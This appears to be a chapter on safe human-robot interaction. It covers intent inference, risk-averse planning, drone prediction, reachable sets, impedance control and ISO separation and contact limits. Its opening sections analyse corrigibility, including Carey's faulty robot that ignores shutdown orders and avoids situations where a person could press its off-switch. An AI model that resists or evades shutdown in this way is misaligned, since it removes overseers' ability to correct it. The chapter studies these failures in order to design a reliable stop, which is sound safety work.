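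Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can defeat the off-switch argument. In one example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, and both values of θ are equally likely. In one robot out of ten, a wrong sign makes the risky action appear worth 54 when θ = 1. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ = 1, which lowers the average return by 2.5, more than the person can gain in the other cases. An off button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Uncertainty about θ doesn't prevent this failure, because the robot is not uncertain about the part of its reward function that is wrong.

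Carey also describes a fault that the trial period would miss. Suppose the robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the trial, and then always takes the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every later order to shut down.

A missing θ causes a similar problem at the bench. The person wants C, the robot has reached a lead of two for A, and the person says "stop". If the robot assumes that the person wants A or B and makes a mistake 5% of the time, its belief in A falls from 0.94 to 0.46. It now seems unsure which of the two parts to bring, so it starts watching again and will soon approach with A or B, which means the "stop" has only delayed a wrong delivery.

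A robot can also learn so much that it no longer has a reason to wait. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference, and *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reviews the debate about it. One reply is that a robot which has correctly learned what a person wants doesn't need correction. A reader's comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* points out that this reply fails if the robot's model is wrong. A robot convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may dismiss their request for chocolate as a bias. At the bench, each extra movement toward A lowers the highest error rate at which the robot will still accept correction, even if the person wants C and is moving that way only because the part lies on A's side.

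Even with a correct model and a perfectly rational person, a robot may not accept correction if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with a program for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the program is compatible with. All four combinations are equally likely.

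| | Program for version 1 | Program for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person has version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Person has version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the person should agree only when running version 2, which earns the pair an average of 1. They earn more, 1.75 on average, if the assistant runs the version 1 program without asking and asks only about the other. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the person more information makes the assistant ask less often. A robot arm with its own cameras and force sensors will often have information that the person beside it lacks.

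Some later proposals rely less on what the robot infers. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result requires a robot that already aims at the person's reward, and offers a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds separate reward functions to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game.

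### The limit on what one action can reveal

A robot can misread a person even when the true goal is among those it considers and the person makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot who take turns placing four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person places the third and the robot the fourth. One possible goal is an L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The other, called the wide shape here, needs two blocks at the side. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1.

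Suppose the person wants the wide shape and places a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone. Someone who wants the wide shape would always place the block at the side, and someone who wants the L would do so half the time. If b is the robot's initial belief in the wide shape, Bayes' rule gives:

b⁺ = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

A belief of 0.2 in the wide shape rises only to 0.33. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes no mistakes. The robot places its block at the side only if b⁺ is above ½, which requires b to be above ⅓. If its initial belief in the L is above ⅔, it completes the L by putting the last block on top. The person then has no move that leads to the wide shape, because placing the third block on top instead also suggests an L, which the robot completes with a block at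 the side.

#### How expecting teaching removes the limit

A robot that expects teaching assumes that the person chooses a move by predicting how a literal robot would respond. The imagined literal robot usually takes the action that it thinks is best, but sometimes makes mistakes. For b = 0.2 and a β of 1 for the imagined robot, the person's expected rewards are:

| Person's move | Person wants the wide shape | Person wants the L |
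|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the wide shape does better by placing a block at the side. Someone who wants the L does better by placing it at the top, because a block at the side makes the imagined robot a little more likely to add another one there. If people always choose the better move, a block at the side can only mean that the person wants the wide shape. The robot's belief in the wide shape then rises to 1, and it places the last block correctly, as long as its initial belief was above zero.

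Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works perfectly if no two goals share a best move and signalling a goal does not reduce the final reward. The person must also choose the better move reliably. With the values above, a person who is teaching with a β of 5 raises the robot's belief from 0.2 to 0.71, but one with a β of 2 raises it only to 0.42, which is too low. The difference between the moves also depends on the imagined robot's mistakes. If that robot never made any, someone who wanted the L would earn 2 with either move and would have no reason to prefer the top.

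#### When the person is not teaching

Someone who wants the L and isn't thinking about the robot will place the block at the side half the time. The robot that expects teaching takes this as a signal for the wide shape and puts its own block at the side, which spoils the L. If 20% of people want the wide shape and 80% want the L, the average rewards are:

| | People teach | People do not teach |
|---|---|---|
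| Robot expects teaching | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |

In this case, the robot that expects teaching does better on average only if more than half of people teach. The order of these results agrees with a theorem that Milli and Dragan proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019). In any game with a shared reward, a robot that expects teaching from someone who isn't teaching never does better than one that reads a teacher literally.

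They also tested both kinds of robot on demonstrations from 60 people who moved through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles. Some knew their demonstrations would teach someone else. Even from those people's demonstrations, the literal robot inferred the rewards slightly more accurately, though the difference was not significant. About 30% of those asked to teach behaved more like people who weren't teaching. In simulation, this mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching by ten percentage points and hardly affected the literal robot, but it explained only part of the result.

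Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching gives the person more control, whether or not the model is accurate. This is true in their example, because a person who knows the convention can get either shape, while the literal robot builds the L whatever the person does. But their results are calculations, with no human participants or physical robot, and a person at a bench may not know that the robot is reading their first move as a signal.

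### A stop that does not depend on the belief

A physical stop control doesn't depend on the robot interpreting the person correctly. In Carey's example, the value becomes positive again if the system must shut down when told to. The person orders the safe action and then shutdown, and only a faulty robot reaches the second order. The average return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The robot may still prevent the person from using the shutdown button. Carey shows that a faulty robot that knows about the button will avoid situations where the person can press it. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward equals what the robot would otherwise have earned, the robot will avoid the button whenever doing so brings even a tiny benefit. At the bench, a planner might gain by keeping the arm between the person and the button.

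Carey therefore proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that overrides the rest of the system even if the prior or the reward is wrong. The robot should have no incentive to damage or avoid the module and a slight incentive to keep it. In practice, the stop signal should go straight to the part of the system that halts the arm. The Bayes filter can use the signal as evidence later, but the robot should not move again just because its belief has changed.

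Stopping must also be safe. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) includes this in its definition of a robot that people can reliably shut down, because otherwise the robot could avoid being stopped by making shutdown harmful. An arm that drops a heavy part or keeps a hand pinned when it stops would not meet this condition.

Suppose the bench robot has a safe stop and the person correctly decides whether to use it 95% of the time. At a lead of two, bringing the part is worth 8.88 if the person wants A or B, up from 8.24 without the stop. If the person wants C, midway between A and B, the average return over the whole task rises from −24 to −5, even though the robot still assigns C zero probability. These gains require the person to notice the arm and reach the control in time.

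## Keeping people safe when the prediction may be wrong

Other protections work without anyone having to reach a stop control. They differ in how much they rely on assumptions about the person. The table lists them from most to least dependent on the robot's belief.

| Protection | What it relies on | What survives if the belief is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for collisions in the expected reward | The belief, the human model and the size of the penalty | Very little, because the robot multiplies the penalty by a wrong probability |
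| Cap on the probability of a collision | The belief and the human model | The calculated risk stays under the cap, but the real risk may not |
| Risk-averse objective over θ | The list of hypotheses and, to a lesser degree, their probabilities | Protection against values of θ that are unlikely but listed |
| Worst-case bound on where the person could be | The person's present position and top speed | Everything, as long as the person stays within that speed |
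| Limits on speed and contact force | Sensors, brakes and the mass of the arm | Everything, though the arm may still touch the person |

### Protections that use the belief

At a lead of two, the bench robot's belief implies that one delivery in 17 is wrong, so the penalty of 20 lowers the expected reward by only 1.2, but if the person wants part C, every delivery is wrong.

A cap on the robot's estimated chance of error does not protect a person whose goal is missing from its model. Suppose the designer forbids any delivery with more than a 1% estimated chance of being wrong. The robot then has to wait for a lead of four, where its belief is 0.996. For people who want A or B, errors fall from one in 17 to one in 257, and the average return falls from 5.29 to 3.27 because the robot watches for longer. For a person who wants C, midway between A and B, the robot watches 16 movements on average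 and still brings the wrong part, and its return falls from −24 to −36. The cap allows this delivery because the robot calculates the risk as 0.4%.

A risk-averse robot gives up some average return to improve its worst outcomes. A common measure of those outcomes is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.1, the bench robot at a lead of two considers the worst tenth of possible deliveries. More than half of these are wrong and their average return is −7.6, so the robot does better by this measure if it stands aside.

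Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that maximising CVaR is equivalent to maximising expected return against an imagined opponent. The opponent can make bad events more likely by changing the belief over θ or the probabilities of random outcomes within each θ, by a factor of at most 1/α in total. At the bench, it can raise the probability of a wrong delivery tenfold, from 0.059 to 0.59. This doesn't protect a person who wants C, because the robot's belief gives C zero probability, and multiplying that by ten leaves it at zero.

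Risk aversion makes the "something else" hypothesis more useful. If its prior is 0.10, the chance of a wrong delivery after two movements toward A is 0.13. Since that is more than a tenth, the worst tenth of outcomes consists entirely of wrong deliveries, so the risk-averse robot holds back where an ordinary Bayes-optimal robot would bring the part.

Rigter and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated car crossing a town with unknown traffic. An ordinary Bayesian planner earned an average reward of 50.2, but averaged 5.6 on its worst 3% of trips. Their planner, with α = 0.03, raised the average for the worst 3% to 23.5 but lowered the overall average to 29.6. The researchers drew the true traffic conditions for every trip from the planner's own prior, so the test doesn't measure how the planner performs in conditions that the prior leaves out.

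This kind of caution also fades as evidence accumulates. According to *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the risk-averse value starts below the ordinary value and gradually approaches it. That is sensible if the prior includes the truth. But a robot with no hypothesis for C also becomes sure, so it loses its caution while it is still wrong.

CVaR can also be used as a constraint. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) requires the average safety margin over the worst 5% of predicted motions to be at least zero. This implies at least a 95% chance of staying safe over the next 0.6 seconds. In simulation, a robot hand had to push a box into a slot with a gap of 8.75 mm on each side, while its estimate of the slot's position had a standard deviation of 12 mm. With the 95% setting, it succeeded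 in nine of 11 trials and never hit the shelf. With a 50% setting, it succeeded in six and hit the shelf in three.

The guarantee weakens quickly because each new plan may fail 5% of the time. The lower bound on the probability of staying safe reaches zero after 20 plans, or one second at the intended rate. Each plan took about 1.2 seconds to compute, 24 times longer than that rate allows. Each plan's 95% chance of being safe is calculated from the robot's own belief, and Enwerem and colleagues note that the method still needs to be tested with a wrong model.

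### A quadcopter that widens its predictions

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use a probability cap for the person's movements and a worst-case bound for the robot's own. Their robot is a quadcopter drone that flies to a goal in a room where somebody is walking. The person is free to ignore the drone, so the drone has to keep clear.

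The human model is the Boltzmann model, with Q equal to minus the distance the person still has to walk. It therefore predicts a roughly straight path to the goal. The drone repeats these steps:

1. Update a belief over about ten values of β from the person's latest movement.
2. Move that belief slightly toward equal probabilities, so that older movements count for less.
3. Predict the probability of each position at each future moment, averaging over the values of β.
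4. Plan a path to the goal, and reject any point where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%.

A robot arm can use a low β to decide not to learn from a push. The drone uses a low β to widen its predictions, so it can keep flying while it is unsure where the person will go.

In the bench example, a single movement can change where the arm is allowed to go. Suppose the robot is certain that the person wants A, and assigns probability 0.995 to β = 5 and 0.005 to β = 0. It predicts a 0.9% chance that the hand will next move toward B, so the arm may use that side under a 1% cap. If the hand does move toward B, the probability of β = 0 rises to 0.27 and the predicted chance of another such movement rises to 14%, so the arm must keep away. A robot with β fixed at 5 would still predict 0.7%.

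#### Allowing for the drone's own errors

To plan quickly, the software treats the drone as a point that can change speed instantly, up to 0.25 metres per second in each direction. A real drone has momentum and has to tilt before it can turn, so it strays from the plan. Before the flight, a method called FaSTrack computes a box around the planned position and a controller that keeps the drone inside it. The box allows for the worst disturbance, such as a gust of wind, within stated limits.

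The drone must stay out of a 0.3-metre square around the person, at any height. The planner enlarges this square by the size of the box and adds up the probability that the person will be close enough for a collision. This part of the guarantee doesn't depend on what the person wants.

The whole path needs a single figure for risk, and the planner uses the riskiest moment:

P(collision on the path) ≈ max_t P(person is in the enlarged zone at time t)

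The planner can underestimate the risk. If the person might cross the path at either of two moments, with a separate 1% chance each, the total is 2% but the planner counts only 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic, but argue that constant replanning compensates because the drone can change course as soon as the risk rises.

#### What the tests found

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the inferred β with two fixed values: 0.05, which gives very wide predictions, and 10, which gives very narrow ones.

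| Situation | Distance from the person | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks straight to a known goal | Similar for all three | No loss from inferring β |
| Person steps around a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about | Largest with inferred β | Shortest with inferred β |
| Person visits two known goals and then an unlisted one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

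In a demonstration, a real drone also flew around a person. The recorded walkers couldn't react to the simulated drone, which fits the model's assumption that people don't respond to the robot, but in most shared workplaces they do.

In the coffee spill case, the drone with very wide predictions unexpectedly came closer to people than the one that inferred β, possibly because a wide prediction assigns little probability to any one place. The room measured 3.66 metres on each side. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in it, the chance of finding them in a given 0.3-metre square would be 0.67%, below the 1% cap. A tracking box more than about 7 cm wide would push the figure over the cap. With a smaller box, a drone with no information about the person's position could fly anywhere.

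#### What the guarantee covers

Fisac and colleagues state that any such guarantee depends on the human model. Even β = 0 assumes that the person picks each step at random, which someone walking purposefully to an unlisted exit doesn't do. If each step could only go left or right, the model with β = 0 would give ten steps left in a row a probability of about 0.1%. The planner could therefore send the drone exactly where the person is heading. Replanning usually corrects this in time because the drone can move away, not because the original 1% was right.

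### Worst-case sets that change with the evidence

A worst-case bound, which researchers call a reachable set, contains every place the person could reach in a given time, and the robot keeps out of all of them. Because the set doesn't depend on probabilities for the person's position, it covers even a person who walks purposefully to an exit the robot's model doesn't list.

The set of positions a person could reach depends on which movements count as possible. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, adjust the range of possible movements while a robot car watches another driver. A neural network called Trajectron++ predicts the driver's steering and acceleration, with a variance for each. The car compares the prediction with what the driver does, updates its confidence in the prediction, β, and divides each variance by β. At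 the lowest β, 0.03, the standard deviation is 5.8 times the original. The car then finds every position the other vehicle could reach in the next three seconds with controls in the widened range.

Computing such a set from scratch takes too long for a moving car, so the researchers trained a second neural network in advance on a family of ranges. Each collision check during the drive then took 3.7 milliseconds.

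They tested the method in simulation on two recorded scenes in which the prediction was poor. In one, a stationary car in the right-hand lane began a U-turn as the robot car approached at 21 metres per second. With β, the robot car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and braked smoothly to a halt. Without β, it detected the danger at 10.5 metres and crashed despite braking as hard as it could. In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign, and the warning came at 48 metres with β and 6 metres without it.

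The researchers chose the lowest β by hand so that both scenes ended safely, which makes these two successes weak evidence that the method is safe on other roads. The set also doesn't cover the true worst case, because for each control the method keeps only the middle 7.5% of the predicted distribution, a figure they chose to make the sets about as large as those in earlier work. Even at the lowest β, this range covers only about 41% of the original prediction, so a driver can easily do something outside it.

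A newer approach uses measured prediction errors to adjust the safety margin to the situation. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) combines a rule that keeps the robot within a safe region with conformal risk control, a method related to the conformal prediction that Ren and colleagues used for language instructions. In navigation experiments, the combined method reduced collisions while the robot still usually reached its goal. As with language instructions, the guarantee generally holds only in situations like those used for calibration.

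### When no move is permitted

A full worst-case bound on the person's movement would have grounded Fisac and colleagues' drone. A person who starts in the middle of the room and walks at one metre per second can reach any corner within 2.6 seconds. The drone needs almost 15 seconds to cross the room, so no path across it is certain to be safe. Hovering wouldn't satisfy the bound either, because the person could walk into the drone.

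Fisac and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and "liveness", meaning the robot's ability to get anything done. One approach is to count a stationary robot as safe, so that the robot only has to be able to stop before the person reaches it. This works for an arm bolted to a table, but less well for a drone at head height or a car that stops in the middle of a junction.

Designers can also have the robot plan for the worst case only when necessary. Nakamura and Bansal describe earlier systems that store a few reachable sets of different sizes and switch to the one that best fits the person's recent behaviour. With so few sets, none may fit well, and the robot then has to use one that is too large. Other systems work backwards from collisions to find the situations in which the robot could no longer be sure of avoiding one. An efficient planner can control the robot outside those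 situations, and a safety controller takes over when the robot is about to enter one.

A switch triggered by β fails when a person reaches for part C and C lies just behind A, because β stays high. A switch triggered by the distance between the arm and the person still works, because it doesn't depend on which part the person is reaching for.

### Arms that turn softer

An arm can also reduce the harm of a wrong prediction by yielding when someone pushes it. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) describes the usual technique, impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper held it to its planned path. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a person who holds the arm 5 cm off its path feels a force of 50 newtons. At 200 newtons per metre, the force is 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water.

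A designer could lower the arm's stiffness whenever the entropy of the belief is high, so that the arm is soft while intent is unclear and firm once the robot is confident. Cardona and colleagues point out that this works only if the controller receives calibrated uncertainty from the intent estimate. But the bench robot is just as confident when it brings the wrong part to a person who wants C, so the arm would be firm when it should be soft.

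Basing the stiffness on contact limits avoids this problem. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) presents a variable-stiffness controller designed around limits for different parts of the body. However, a soft arm sags under unexpected loads. At a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, an extra kilogram lowers it by 5 cm. Softness also does little to reduce the initial force of an impact, which depends mostly on the arm's mass and speed.

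### Distance and contact limits in industry

Like the emergency braking that Uber had switched off in Tempe, the protections in industrial safety rules work without knowing the person's goal. The main international standard for robots at work is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has one part for the robot and one for the complete installation. The second part (ISO, 2025) includes most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier document on people and robots working together. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because an arm that passes every test can still be dangerous if it is holding a knife, so safety has to be judged for the whole application.

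Two methods in the standard are especially relevant to the bench. Speed and separation monitoring stops the arm before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force below set limits.

Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, worked out both for a 24-kilogram arm moving at up to one metre per second. The protective separation distance is

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

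| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person moves at 1.6 m/s while the arm reacts (0.1 s) and stops (0.43 s) | 0.85 m |
| S_r | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the arm moves while braking | 0.22 m |
| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0 m |
| Z_d, Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm | Almost 0 m |

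The total is 1.17 metres. Svarny and colleagues used the arm's average speed during braking, which is a little less cautious than the rule. With the full speed, the distance would be 1.38 metres. The 1.6 metres per second is a standard walking speed, which *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives as the value to use when no sensor measures the person's speed. The bound therefore assumes that the person moves no faster than this, and someone who lunges faster could reach the arm before it stops.

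A slower arm can come closer to a person. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) turns the same rule into a speed limit that depends on distance. For Svarny and colleagues' arm, assuming steady braking, the limit is about 0.39 metres per second at half a metre from the person and zero at 16 cm. An arm that follows this rule can't put a part into somebody's hand while it is moving. It can hold still while the person takes the part, or the designer can allow contact and limit the force.

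The contact limits come from pain thresholds, as *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains. The calculation assumes that all the energy of the impact goes into compressing the body part, which acts like a spring:

½ μ v² = F² / 2k, so v = F / √(μk)

For an impact on one square centimetre of the chest, Svarny and colleagues used a maximum force F of 240 newtons and a spring stiffness k of 25,000 newtons per metre. The reduced mass μ of the chest (40 kg) and the moving parts of the arm (about 12 kg) is 9.2 kg. These values give a maximum permitted speed of 0.50 metres per second. The researchers set the arm to 0.42 metres per second to leave a margin. They stopped it when the person's head came near, because ISO/TS 15066 did not allow a moving arm to strike the head.

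They then combined the two methods. The arm ran at full speed while the person was far away, slowed to 0.42 metres per second as the person approached, and stopped only when the person's head was too close. In a mock task, this was the fastest of the shared-workspace arrangements they tried. But they located the person with an ordinary depth camera and body-tracking software, neither of which had a safety rating, so the experiment shows how to apply the rules, but the system itself does not meet them.

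### Whether a belief can count toward compliance

The separation formula has no term for the person's intent, so raising the robot's belief that they are about to reach for A from 0.5 to 0.94 doesn't change the required distance. The contact limit doesn't depend on intent either.

The 2025 edition also makes it hard to introduce a learned belief in other ways. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared it with the earlier documents in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The separation formula is now binding. The table of contact limits remains advisory, but the main text refers to it and requires installers to measure contact forces and pressures. Safety functions, such as speed monitoring, must meet minimum reliability levels. Installers must document their settings and protect them from unauthorised changes, for example with checksums.

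If a designer wants the arm to move faster when the robot is confident about a person's intent, the robot's belief has to be part of a safety function. The designer must then show that this function meets the required reliability level for everyone who might use the bench, including people who want C. No result for the intent models described so far comes close to showing this, so a learned belief probably can't replace any of the required limits today.

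Within the safety limits, the policy can still choose which part to fetch, when to ask, and whether to slow the arm earlier than the rules require. The 2022 planner similarly uses uncertain estimates of where people are to find faster paths. The speed limit near a person applies whether or not those estimates are right, so a wrong estimate makes the robot take longer but doesn't reduce the person's protection.

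### Homes and humanoids

These rules cover factories and similar workplaces. The standard excludes consumer products, healthcare, service robots that the public can approach, and the hazards of driving a robot on a mobile base (ISO, 2025). It would not cover a kitchen robot that infers recipes, and would only partly cover the insect-hotel robot, since that robot drives around the workshop to fetch its parts.

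Safety rules for humanoids are further behind. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that the safety standards researchers apply lag behind the technology. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (September 2026) reported that none of five planned ISO documents on the safety of humanoid and legged robots had appeared when a trade magazine checked. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, whether or not those documents are ready.

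A first international standard for walking robots exists, according to the Russian news report *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026). It tests how well they handle stairs, slopes and obstacles, not how safely they behave near people. A working group has also asked experts for input on robots' social behaviour. HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* lists distance, touch, gaze and timing among the behaviours to standardise.

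Humanoids also need a different way to stop, because a robot that balances on two legs can fall on someone if it loses power. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. The robot only has to detect the person, not predict where they are going.
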